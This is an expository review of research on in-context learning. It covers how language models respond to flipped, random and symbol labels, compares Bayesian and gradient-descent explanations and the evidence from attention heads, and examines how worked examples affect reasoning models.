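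If instruction tuning teaches a model to rely on the meaning of labels, other training should be able to teach it to rely on the demonstrations instead. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this with Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned the models on prompts from 22 classification datasets, with 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, drawn from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. Good reviews might be labeled "4817" and bad ones "lamp" in one prompt, and have two other symbols in the next. A model can't infer the right answers from these labels alone, so the training rewards it for using the demonstrations.

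None of the training prompts had flipped labels. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested flipping on two-class datasets that the models had not seen in either round of tuning, with four demonstrations per class. They flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the test set, so a higher score means that a model followed the flip more often. The other two columns of the table show accuracy with ordinary labels, averaged over 11 datasets.

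| Change after symbol tuning, in points | Flipped labels | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Ordinary labels, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | +26.5 | −6.3 | −7.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | +33.7 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | +34.0 | +2.2 | +1.4 |

The gains are large mainly because the models started so low. After symbol tuning, the average score with flipped labels was still not significantly better than guessing. The largest model gained 34 points to end near 50%, so before tuning it had followed the flipped labels in only about one case in six. The symbol-tuned models did clearly better than guessing on three datasets, again including SUBJ.

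On average, the symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as, or better than, the original PaLM models, which had no instruction tuning. Symbol tuning therefore roughly undid the effect of instruction tuning on this ability, but the models still didn't follow flipped labels reliably. PaLM probably did no better in these tests because they used only eight demonstrations, while the earlier PaLM experiment used 32.

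Most of the change came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps of training, compared with 40,000 steps of instruction tuning for the two smaller models. For the smallest model, 1,000 steps took 16 minutes on 64 chips. When Wei, Hou and colleagues mixed symbol data with ordinary instruction data, a 16% share of symbol data gave most of the benefit on prompts with arbitrary or ordinary labels, but the ability to follow flipped labels kept growing as that share increased.

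Flan-PaLM recovered so quickly, from data with no flipped labels, that it probably hadn't lost the ability to learn a reversed pairing. More likely, the instruction tuning had changed how much weight the model gave to the label words relative to the demonstrations. MetaICL may have undergone a similar shift in the other direction, since its extra training on correctly labelled prompts left it almost indifferent to the pairing. In the smallest Flan-PaLM model, the weight shifted too far toward the demonstrations, and the model lost accuracy on ordinary labels, where the semantic prior would have helped.

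### Why more examples may not be enough

A model that learns from its prompt should follow flipped labels more closely as the prompt includes more examples of them. Kossen and colleagues tested this by fitting as many flipped demonstrations as they could into the prompt. The models learned to predict flipped labels significantly better than guessing, but their predictions remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping.

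Kossen and colleagues measure certainty by entropy. For two labels, entropy is 0 when a model gives one label all the probability and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when it gives each half. On SST-2, LLaMa-2-7B's entropy at the longest prompt length was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. Entropy can't be negative, so it was at least 0.52 with flipped labels, and the model gave its top label less than 80% of the probability on average.

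The gap was not consistently smaller in larger models. On SST-2 it fell to 0.17 in LLaMa-2-70B, but on AG News, where four labels allow a larger range, it grew from 0.75 in the smallest LLaMa-2 model to 1.00 in the largest. For the subjective and objective sentences, the gap was at most 0.10 in any LLaMa-2 model, which fits the idea that these labels are easy to flip because the models' prior for them is weak.

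Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the 2023 claim about size. Their smaller models did change their predictions in response to flipped labels, and their larger ones did not fully override what they had learned in pre-training. Part of the disagreement comes from using different standards. Wei and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell below 50%, while Kossen and colleagues tested whether a model became as confident in the flipped labels as in the ordinary ones. A model's accuracy can easily fall below 50% while it remains less confident in the flipped labels.

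A strong semantic prior alone would not explain a permanent gap, because enough demonstrations would overcome it. Suppose a reader at first gives the reversed code a one-in-a-million chance and judges 90% of reviews correctly. Each flipped label on a review the reader judges correctly makes the reversed code nine times as likely relative to the ordinary one, and each misjudged review reduces that ratio by the same factor. On average, about eight demonstrations would make the two codes equally likely, and twenty would leave hardly any doubt that the code is reversed. If the models' certainty really levels off short of that, they are combining the prior and the demonstrations in some other way.

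Kossen and colleagues also tried telling the model that the labels were flipped, by putting one of three instructions before the demonstrations: that "negative" means "positive" and vice versa, that the model should ignore all prior knowledge, or that it should flip the meaning of all answers. On SST-2, these instructions helped LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B when there were few demonstrations. With many demonstrations, performance levelled off at the same point as without the instructions. In LLaMa-2-70B, the instructions had little effect even with few demonstrations.

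None of these models had been trained with human feedback to follow instructions, so current assistants might respond differently. Kossen and colleagues expect that a more capable model could reverse all its answers from the instruction alone. They are less sure that flipped demonstrations would then improve its performance further, as ordinary demonstrations do.

The models' context windows also limited the experiment to at most about 140 short reviews, so Kossen and colleagues could only argue from the shape of the curves that more examples would not close the gap. Agarwal and colleagues tested flipped labels with much longer prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), and later papers interpret their results differently. Krishna Kumar cites the work as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual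 Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a language model learning the flipped mapping in the same test. Both can be right if hundreds of examples are enough for some models but not for others.

*Belief Dynamics* also repeats the test, using sentences from financial news and three sentiment labels, and measures the probability that the model gives to the flipped label. The model eventually adopted the flipped labels, but this took many more examples than getting it to take on a persona. The paper also combines the examples with activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, here from the standard labels towards the flipped ones. A formula based on the number of examples and the strength of the push predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.96 on data not used to fit it.

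So the levelling off that Kossen and colleagues saw may not be a general limit. They have good evidence for the models and prompt lengths they tested, but a prompt several times as long could give a different result.

### Later examples weigh more

In all these experiments the share of flipped labels was the same throughout a prompt. Kossen and colleagues also changed the labelling partway. They compared three sequences, each with N ordinary and N flipped demonstrations:

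- The ordinary labels come first, followed by the flipped ones.
- The flipped labels come first, followed by the ordinary ones.
- The two kinds alternate from one demonstration to the next.

Each sequence gives the model equally many examples of both labellings. If the model weighted all the examples equally, its final predictions would be the same in the three cases. For almost all the tasks and models, the predictions differed significantly. They started to change as soon as the labelling changed, and by the end the model favoured whichever labelling it had seen last. The experiment included only models and tasks for which flipped labels had worked well on their own.

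The model gives more weight to how the recent examples pair reviews with labels. This differs from repeating recent labels, because each stretch of the prompt contains both "positive" and "negative", so copying the latest label would not favour either code.

Kossen and colleagues treat the result as a departure from ordinary learning algorithms, which they expect to use all the data equally. That description is fair, but the departure isn't necessarily an error. If the first 20 reviews in a document follow one convention and the next 20 follow the opposite one, a sensible reader will conclude that the convention has changed and apply the new one to review 41. The alternating sequence gives no such reason to prefer either. A better test of whether models overweight recent examples simply because they are recent would mix the two conventions in random order and vary only which was more common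 near the end.

The order effect and the levelling off matter for anyone who relies on a prompt to control a model. Kossen and colleagues warn that examples or instructions meant to align a model may not replace what it learned in pre-training, and that a user's later input may override them.

### Current models

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no flipped-label test on a 2026 frontier model, and the older results don't allow a confident prediction. Current models can take in far more demonstrations than LLaMa-2 could, which should help them follow flipped labels. But they have also had much more training after the initial text prediction, and in PaLM such training made the model follow flipped labels less. A useful test would compare a base model with its tuned version on several hundred flipped demonstrations, with no instruction that names the ordinary labels. It would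 also need at least one task with three or more labels, so that following the demonstrations doesn't look the same as guessing.

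## Explanations of how a model uses its examples

In the most developed theory of in-context learning, the model infers which familiar task a prompt contains. In another account, the model runs something like a training algorithm on the examples as it processes them. Other researchers have looked inside models to find the parts responsible for in-context learning.

### Examples as evidence about a familiar task

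In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that each training document follows a hidden pattern, which they call a concept. A short biography, for example, usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. A prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" requires the same inference, and the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

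In their formula, the prediction is a weighted average over all concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The weight p(concept | prompt) is the concept's posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability, which reflects how common it was in training, times the probability of the prompt under that concept. With more examples, one concept can take nearly all the weight. The examples select this concept from those the model already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

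A few-shot prompt jumps between unrelated examples in a way that ordinary documents rarely do. One example might end with "German" and the next begin with "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that wouldn't appear in a biography. Each jump adds misleading evidence about the task. Xie and colleagues prove that a model that fits its training data perfectly still approaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate, provided the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the jumps. Longer examples help, and both the inputs and the labels provide evidence.

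Tests of the theory used small models trained from scratch on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older design. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when its transitions were random. It also failed on prompts built from new concepts, as expected if examples can only select among concepts the model learned in training.

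A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab applies the theory to random labels. Random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing of inputs with labels and add some noise. The rest of the film prompt still indicates that the task is sentiment classification.

### How many flipped labels should it take?

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this explains. Suppose a model considers only two concepts for the film prompt, ordinary sentiment labels and reversed ones. Before it sees any examples, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of the ordinary labels. Under either concept, a label follows the rule 90% of the time and is a mistake otherwise. A correct label is then nine times as likely under the ordinary concept (0.9 against 0.1), and a flipped label is nine times as likely under the reversed one. After c correct and w flipped labels, the odds are

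999 × 9^(c − w)

Three flipped examples reduce the odds to 999/729, or about 1.4 to 1, so the ordinary concept is still more probable. A fourth reduces them to 999/6,561, or 0.15 to 1, which gives the reversed concept a probability of 87%.

Random labels do less damage because the correct and flipped ones mostly cancel out. With 16 labels, the ordinary concept remains the more likely one if at least seven are correct. Labels chosen by coin toss would meet that threshold in about 77% of prompts, and the model would then keep its usual answers. On this account, random labels can be nearly harmless because they usually leave enough correct examples.

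Flipped labels are harder for the Bayesian account to explain because, taken literally, it predicts that small models would follow them far more often than they do. Many of the small models that Wei and colleagues tested kept mostly to the ordinary labels after 32 flipped examples. On the Bayesian account, this would require prior odds in favor of the ordinary labels above 9³², or about 3 × 10³⁰ to 1. Training sets contain trillions of words (around 10¹³), which could not plausibly provide enough evidence to justify such odds.

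### When the model doesn't know how reliable the labels are

The illustration assumed that the model knows the error rate of the labels. If it doesn't, it can treat a run of flipped labels as a sign that the labeller was careless. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, use a form of prior that can express this. It has two parameters, α and β, which work like counts of earlier examples with the usual label and with a new one. After n examples with the new label, the probability of the usual label is

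α / (α + β + n)

With α = 0.3 and β = 0.01, this probability starts at 0.968 and falls to 0.091 after three examples. With α = 3 and β = 0.1, it also starts at 0.968 but falls only to 0.492 after three. So two models can start with the same probability but need very different amounts of evidence to change it. Dalal and Misra suggest, from intuition rather than measurement, that larger models adapt faster because they spread probability over many more labels, which makes their prior for any two labels weaker.

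The same formula can describe doubt about the labels in the film prompt. Let α = 36 and β = 4, as if the model had already seen 40 labels, of which 36 had their ordinary meaning. Like the model in the first illustration, this one expects 90% of labels to be correct, but it revises that figure as it reads. The table gives the probability of the ordinary label for a new review, calculated from these invented priors:

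| Labels in the prompt | Reliability fixed at 90%, prior odds 999 to 1 | Reliability unknown, α = 36 and β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 4 flipped | 21% | 82% |
| 32 flipped | 10% | 50% |
| 140 flipped | 10% | 20% |
| 16 random, half of them correct | 90% | 79% |
| 140 random, half of them correct | 90% | 59% |

The account largely holds up if the error rate is unknown. A prior equivalent to about 40 examples can then withstand nearly 32 flipped labels, without astronomical odds. With random labels, the model still chooses the ordinary label but gives it less probability. Kossen and colleagues saw something similar in Falcon-7B-Instruct, which assigned less probability to the right label but lost little accuracy.

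This account has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, so it can fit almost any single result. A fairer test would estimate those numbers from results with flipped labels, then use them to predict results with random labels. The formula also implies that flipped examples keep having an effect, whereas Kossen and colleagues saw the effect level off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers better support for the Bayesian view. It treats in-context learning in large models as inference over hidden concepts, and its formula made accurate predictions on new data.

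### Tasks that are new to the model

Selection among known concepts can't easily explain how models learned to tell two people's private messages apart. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges a similar difficulty with GPT-3, which could learn an artificial task that mapped sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a concept may have several parts that a model can recombine. Training text contains plenty of swapping and copying, so a model might combine a familiar task with a familiar operation such as swapping the labels.

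*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) extends the mathematics to new tasks. In its model, each task is a linear rule, and similar tasks form groups. One group might have slopes near 1 and inputs near 1, while another has slopes near −1 and inputs near −1. Examples change how probable the ideal reader considers each group, and within each group they pull the expected slope towards the one the examples follow. With few examples, the choice of group matters most, so the reader retrieves a familiar task. As examples accumulate, the slope can move away from anything common in training, and the reader learns a new task.

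This model predicts that a few examples can lower performance by making the wrong familiar task look right, and that more examples then restore it. It also predicts that random labels help at first, because they still point to the right task, but do harm once the reader starts to fit them. Lin and Lee found this later decline in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4. They say earlier papers missed it because the prompts in those papers had too few examples. In the illustration with two concepts, the chance that random labels reverse the conclusion also rises with the number of examples, from 6% with four to 23% with 16 and 40% with 140.

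### Whether models obey Bayes' rule

A model could resemble a Bayesian reader without following Bayes' rule exactly. One way to test whether it follows the rule is to let it add to its own prompt. Suppose it gives a review a 70% chance of being positive. It then writes another labelled review, which goes into the prompt, and answers the original question again. The new answer might be 76% or 56%, but over many such additions the average must stay at 70%. If the average drifted, the model would be learning from text it had made up. Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property, and it applies to a Bayesian reader when the order of the examples carries no information.

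Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models against this requirement. According to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024), they found violations and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The order effects that Kossen and colleagues found also count against exact Bayesian inference. However, Xie and colleagues trained small transformers on text that fits the theory, and the accuracy of these models also varied by 10 to 40 points when the same four examples came in a different order. A model that is sensitive to order may therefore still approximate Bayesian inference.

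Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, set out to challenge the assumption that language models cannot update their beliefs in a principled way, but found that the models generally violate Bayes' rule. Their tests range from epistemological examples to numerical benchmarks, so the results are only indirect evidence about few-shot labelling.

Despite its title, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) leaves room for such violations. It splits a model's error into two parts:

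error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap measures how far the trained model is from the ideal Bayesian predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. A model can therefore be more or less Bayesian, so it is useful to measure the gap for a given model and prompt.

### Examples as training data for a temporary rule

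Lin and Lee also review work that compares in-context learning to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights step by step in ordinary training. A short calculation shows the connection. Let each input xᵢ be a list of numbers and each label yᵢ either 1 or −1, and take a linear rule that predicts w · x. If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, where η sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then

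η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Each example counts toward its own label, and counts for more if its input resembles the new one. Attention also computes sums weighted by similarity, and several papers have proved that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. A transformer could therefore fit a temporary rule to the examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

This simple rule has no semantic prior, so it behaves like the pairing-only reader in the first section, unlike most real models. The rule could start from something learned in pre-training instead of from zero, but that starting point would then work like a Bayesian prior. The two accounts are compatible, because a model could approximate Bayesian inference through gradient descent. However, much of the evidence for the gradient descent account comes from transformers trained on regression problems, and it is unclear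 how well it applies to models trained on text.

Krishna Kumar groups the two accounts as theories in which a model can adopt any consistent pairing, and contrasts them with the view that examples only refine existing knowledge. This is a fair description of the gradient-descent account, but it doesn't fit the account by Xie and colleagues, whose models failed on concepts absent from training.

### Heads for the label set and heads for the choice of label

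A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. At every position, the heads add their output to a running list of numbers, and the list at the last position determines the next word. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The further the last position's list points in the direction of "positive", the more probable that word becomes.

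*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* uses this geometry to classify heads. The directions for "positive" and "negative" define a plane. A head gets a high recognition score if its output has a large component in that plane, whichever label it favours. It gets a high learning score if that component points towards the correct label and away from the wrong one. The paper scores every head on prompts with eight demonstrations, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and compares the top 3% of each kind:

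| | Recognition heads | Learning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the model | deeper layers | earlier layers |
| What they attend to | labels of the demonstrations | mostly the new input |
| From one dataset to another | largely the same heads | mostly different heads |
| Answers within the label set after removal | drop from nearly 100% to about 20% | drop by about 10% |
| Accuracy after removal | drops drastically | drops by about 30% |

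The recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next. At the final "Sentiment:" of the film prompt, an induction head would look back at the labels that followed each earlier "Sentiment:".

In the same paper, adding the output of the recognition heads to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy to few-shot levels, while adding the output of the learning heads helped less. This fits the earlier evidence that, on familiar tasks, much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from getting the model to answer with one of the task's labels. The learning heads helped more when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels.

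The names of the heads can mislead. Pan and colleagues include using prior knowledge to choose the answer in task recognition, whereas here recognition covers only the label set. A head that responds to "Beautifully shot" in the new review by pushing the model towards "positive" therefore counts as a learning head, even if it ignores the demonstrations and only applies the semantic prior. This is plausible because the learning heads attend mostly to the new input.

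A test with arbitrary labels such as "0" and "1" partly answers this objection. Removing the learning heads hurt performance about as much as it did with ordinary labels, so these heads apparently contribute even when the semantic prior can't supply the answer. Removing the recognition heads had little effect with the arbitrary labels, which the paper presents as confirmation that the two kinds of head are independent. But the model still had to identify "0" and "1" as the possible answers, so other parts of it must have helped with recognition.

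### Do the two abilities compete?

A model might also gain one of these abilities at the expense of the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested this with copies of models saved at 16 points during pre-training, plus the final version. They measured task recognition by accuracy with random labels and task learning by accuracy with symbol labels. They counted the two abilities as competing if, from one copy to the next, one accuracy rose by more than a point while the other fell by more than a point. They defined the intensity of the competition as the fall divided by the rise.

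All eight models in the main comparison showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time. Within the Pythia family, larger models showed it earlier but usually less intensely. Across models, average intensity correlated at −0.591 with final few-shot accuracy, so models with less intense competition tended to be more accurate. If this correlation was calculated from the same eight models, chance alone would produce one at least as strong about one time in eight.

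Another, simpler explanation for the changes in accuracy is that the model is getting better at using the pairing, which should raise its accuracy with symbols but also make random labels mislead it more. Some of the apparent competition may also be noise, since two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random move in opposite directions about half the time.

The paper's method combines the saved copy that does best with random labels and the one that does best with symbols. Two small models combined this way outperformed a single model with more than twice their total parameters. This practical result doesn't depend on whether the abilities truly compete.

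### A right answer that later layers overwrite

Researchers can read a provisional answer from a model's middle layer by treating that layer's numbers as if they came from the last layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, did this for prompts with correct and incorrect demonstrations. The two kinds of prompt led to similar answers in early layers, but the answers diverged sharply at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with incorrect demonstrations kept falling. Halawi and colleagues traced part of this decline to attention heads in late layers that copy false labels from the demonstrations, and removing these heads made the decline smaller.

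*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of heads that take part in handling false demonstrations. It also warns against removing heads to make a model more truthful, because the same heads help with useful tasks such as ciphers and base-8 addition.

Liu investigated why eight "cat" labels make a model call a dog a cat. Liu mainly used activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal activity from its run on one prompt into its run on another to see how the answer changes. Liu copied attention activity from prompts with balanced labels into prompts with only "cat" labels, keeping the description of the dog the same.

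In Pythia-1B, copying the activity of three of the 16 layers raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost as high as the 44.3% with balanced labels. Liu reports that this recovers 98.4% of the difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 112%. The average recovery over all 560 sets of three layers was only 18%. Four of the model's 128 heads were enough to recover 88%. But switching off the heads that most favoured "cat" did not prevent the failure, so other heads can apparently take over.

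Patching shows where the labels affect the answer, but not that the model had already computed the right one. Liu's evidence for that comes from readings of middle layers, reported in most detail for Llama-3.2-1B. With both kinds of prompt, layers 9 to 11 favoured "dog" over "cat" almost 100% of the time. By layer 14, that share had fallen to 0% with eight "cat" labels, while with balanced labels accuracy ended at 49%.

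These readings are weaker evidence of an overwritten answer than they seem. They cover only descriptions of dogs, so a middle layer that always favoured "dog" would also score 100%. Readings for descriptions of cats would show whether the middle layers distinguish the two animals. Even with balanced labels, the later layers reduced accuracy to chance.

Liu argues that the results contradict the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues in two ways. First, a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb" matches no known concept, so a model using Bayesian inference should go back to meaningful answers. The models instead gave 42 to 67% of the probability to the nonsense words in the prompt. Second, Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the right answer and then discard it.

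Neither argument is decisive. A Bayesian reader can have a concept for lists in which each item is followed by an arbitrary word from a small set. Simple counting also gives similar numbers. If the reader's prior is equivalent to m examples spread thinly over the whole vocabulary, then after eight examples the reader assigns the words in the prompt a total probability of 8 / (8 + m), which is 42 to 67% when m is between about 4 and 11.

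The discarded answer doesn't contradict the Bayesian theory, because Bayes' rule constrains only the final probabilities, not the order in which a model computes them. A model could work out its usual answer in the middle layers and adjust it to the demonstrations in the later ones, which would be a natural way to combine a prior with evidence. That order would also fit the finding that recognition heads are in deeper layers than learning heads. Liu's order effect is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the position of a single "dog" label wouldn't matter to a Bayesian reader who treats the examples as interchangeable.

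## Worked solutions as examples for stronger models

Most of the experiments so far ask a model to choose one of a few labels. When the model has to work out its answer, as in a maths problem, a demonstration can also show the steps leading to the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An experimenter can then damage the steps without changing the question.

### Damaged steps in 2022

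In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) altered the worked solutions in prompts, testing mainly the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In one of the original demonstrations, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The solution adds the four new toys to the five he had, giving 5 + 4 = 9. One altered version has false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7. Another keeps the question about Shawn's toys but gives steps about Teddy's cookies, with the same numbers.

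The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on a task of judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For the sports task, the steps give the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to.

| Steps in the demonstrations | GSM8K | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 10.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct steps | 27.4% | 93.7% |
| Placeholders instead of numbers or actions | 25.7% | 92.1% |
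| False equations, or the wrong sport | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| Different people and things from the question | 16.6% | 69.2% |
| Equations or bare structure, no other text | 10.0% | 74.1% |

On GSM8K, demonstrations with false equations kept 83% of the gain from showing steps, while those with steps about other people and things than those in the question kept only 38%. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the steps may mainly show the model what to carry over from the question into its answer, rather than how to solve the problem. After seeing mismatched steps, the model often wrote about sweaters when asked about apples. It had apparently learned from the prompt that the steps should be about something else, which made its answers worse.

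The sports result limits how far one can generalise from the false equations. An equation such as 5 + 3 = 7 contains no rule that could mislead a model on another problem, much like the wrong multiple-choice answers in the experiments by Min and colleagues. But accuracy on the sports task fell to about the level of guessing, because the task depends entirely on comparing two sports and steps that name the wrong one damage the method itself.

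### Eight worked examples against none

PaLM solved barely a quarter of the GSM8K problems with the original prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, solves 86% without demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether worked examples still help models this strong (*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, 2025). They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

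Cheng and colleagues first found a fault in common evaluation software, which takes the last number in the output as the answer. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer in a box as instructed, and the software marked some correct answers wrong. With demonstrations, models wrote answers in a form the software could read, so the demonstrations seemed to improve reasoning. Part of this benefit remained even when they replaced the questions and solutions in the demonstrations with "xxx" and kept only a closing phrase that introduced the answer. Format plays a similar role in classification.

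With the scoring corrected, they compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice, similarity to the test question and a preference for solutions with many steps. In most cases accuracy was about the same as with no examples, or lower. Varying the number of examples made little difference. The best method beat zero-shot prompting by around 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K, or about three of its 1,319 problems.

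Some weaker models did clearly benefit from examples: the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, and the very small Llama 3.2 1B. But Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is newer and much smaller than Qwen 7B, did best with no examples, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model benefits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models have already seen a lot of step-by-step reasoning in training.

The examples may have been too easy, so the researchers replaced the standard solutions with ones written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new examples usually worked better than the standard eight and occasionally beat zero-shot prompting by a small margin.

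They also garbled the examples by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy mostly held up, especially in the largest model. Measurements also showed that the model paid little attention to the examples. The researchers concluded from both results that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

"Ignore" is too strong a word for what the model does with the examples. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were on the same problems. The outcome therefore differed on 183 problems, or 14% of the test, with almost equal numbers of gains and losses. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the examples subtly influencing the model's reasoning. Any change to a prompt's wording may have a similar effect, so the difference doesn't prove that the model used the solutions. But it does show that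 equal accuracy can't establish that the examples had no influence.

The attention measurements are also weak evidence, because Bai and colleagues found that information from the words of a demonstration can reach the answer indirectly, through the template words around them.

### Good solutions that lower accuracy

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, often do worse with worked examples than without. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether low-quality examples were to blame. For each test question, they gave the model the closest problems from a collection of 114,000, along with high-quality solutions in the form of long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They tested five models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 family and a series that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

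Accuracy fell in every model on both tests. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one example lowered it by roughly 6 to 16%, and three examples by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the losses were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. The AIME figures are rough because the year's two exams contain only 30 problems. Two of the models had learned from R1's traces, so an unfamiliar style of reasoning can't explain their losses.

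Wang and colleagues identify two causes. Either a model mistakes a similar-looking question for the one in the example and copies steps from it, or it fails to extract the example's useful strategy and apply it.

The paper's illustration of copying isn't convincing. The example and the test question both use the digits 1 to 8, and the test question requires a number divisible by 22. The model copied the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, and concluded that the digits in odd positions sum to 18, as do those in even positions. The paper treats this conclusion as a mistake, but it is true if each digit appears once. The digits sum to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, and 22 is too large, so it has to be zero. The model may still have reached the conclusion by bad reasoning, and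 it also needed an even last digit for the number to be divisible by 22.

The case for failed strategy transfer is clearer. The example forbids certain pairs of neighbours and lists them all. The test question asks for a choice of chairs in which no chosen chair has two chosen neighbours, which rules out three in a row. The model ruled out two in a row instead. It missed the useful method of listing the forbidden patterns and ended up with a rule like the one in the example. This could equally count as copying, so the two causes are hard to tell apart.

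To see where the damage occurs, Wang and colleagues divide the model's work into two stages. With D for the demonstrations, x for the question, z for the model's reasoning and y for its answer,

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

The examples can affect the reasoning, the final answer, or both. Removing them after the model had written its reasoning but before it answered gave higher accuracy than the ordinary one-example prompt, but lower accuracy than zero-shot prompting. Some of the harm the examples do therefore seems to come from their effect on the reasoning.

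Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve, turns the example into advice before the model uses it:

1. The model compares the two questions and states how they resemble each other and how they differ.
2. It reads the example's solution in light of this comparison and writes down which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from this advice, without seeing the example's solution.

An extended version also has the model check and revise its reasoning. It raised accuracy on AIME over direct answering by 12 points for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 6.7 points for Qwen3 1.7B. With the basic version, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. The examples therefore seem to have contained something useful after all.

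The gains could also come from the extra work, since the model writes a comparison and an analysis before it starts on the question. Wang and colleagues report that their method also beat other ways of using more computation on a question. A more direct control would run the same steps with an unrelated example.

### Correct examples with changed inputs

Accuracy fell with these examples even though nobody had added errors to them. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* directly tests whether a demonstration can be correct without being useful. It changes a demonstration's input from x to x̃ and labels it g(x̃), where g is the true rule of the task, so the changed demonstration is as correct as the original.

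The first test uses film reviews, with labels and no reasoning steps. A sentence such as "I can say this film is wonderful", labelled positive, becomes "I can't say this film is wonderful", labelled negative. As a control, the paper replaces the reviews with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east. The prompts have 32 demonstrations, and the test reviews are unedited:

| Model | No examples | Ordinary | All edited | All neutral facts |
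|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

Correct examples lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 40 points below its zero-shot score. The neutral facts lowered it much less, so the content of the edited reviews must matter. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* suggests that the model learns the reversal in sentences like "I can't say" and applies it to ordinary reviews. A reader who overlooks the "can't" would see flipped labels, with "wonderful" marked negative every time.

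Ordinary examples can be just as harmful when the test sentences have been edited. On edited reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 93.6% with no examples, 48.0% with 32 ordinary ones and 88.7% with 32 edited ones. According to the paper, this is because examples help when they resemble the test cases in kind and can harm when they don't. But results from two small models contradict this explanation, since edited examples lowered the scores of Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B on edited reviews to 28.8% and 15.8%, below their scores with ordinary examples.

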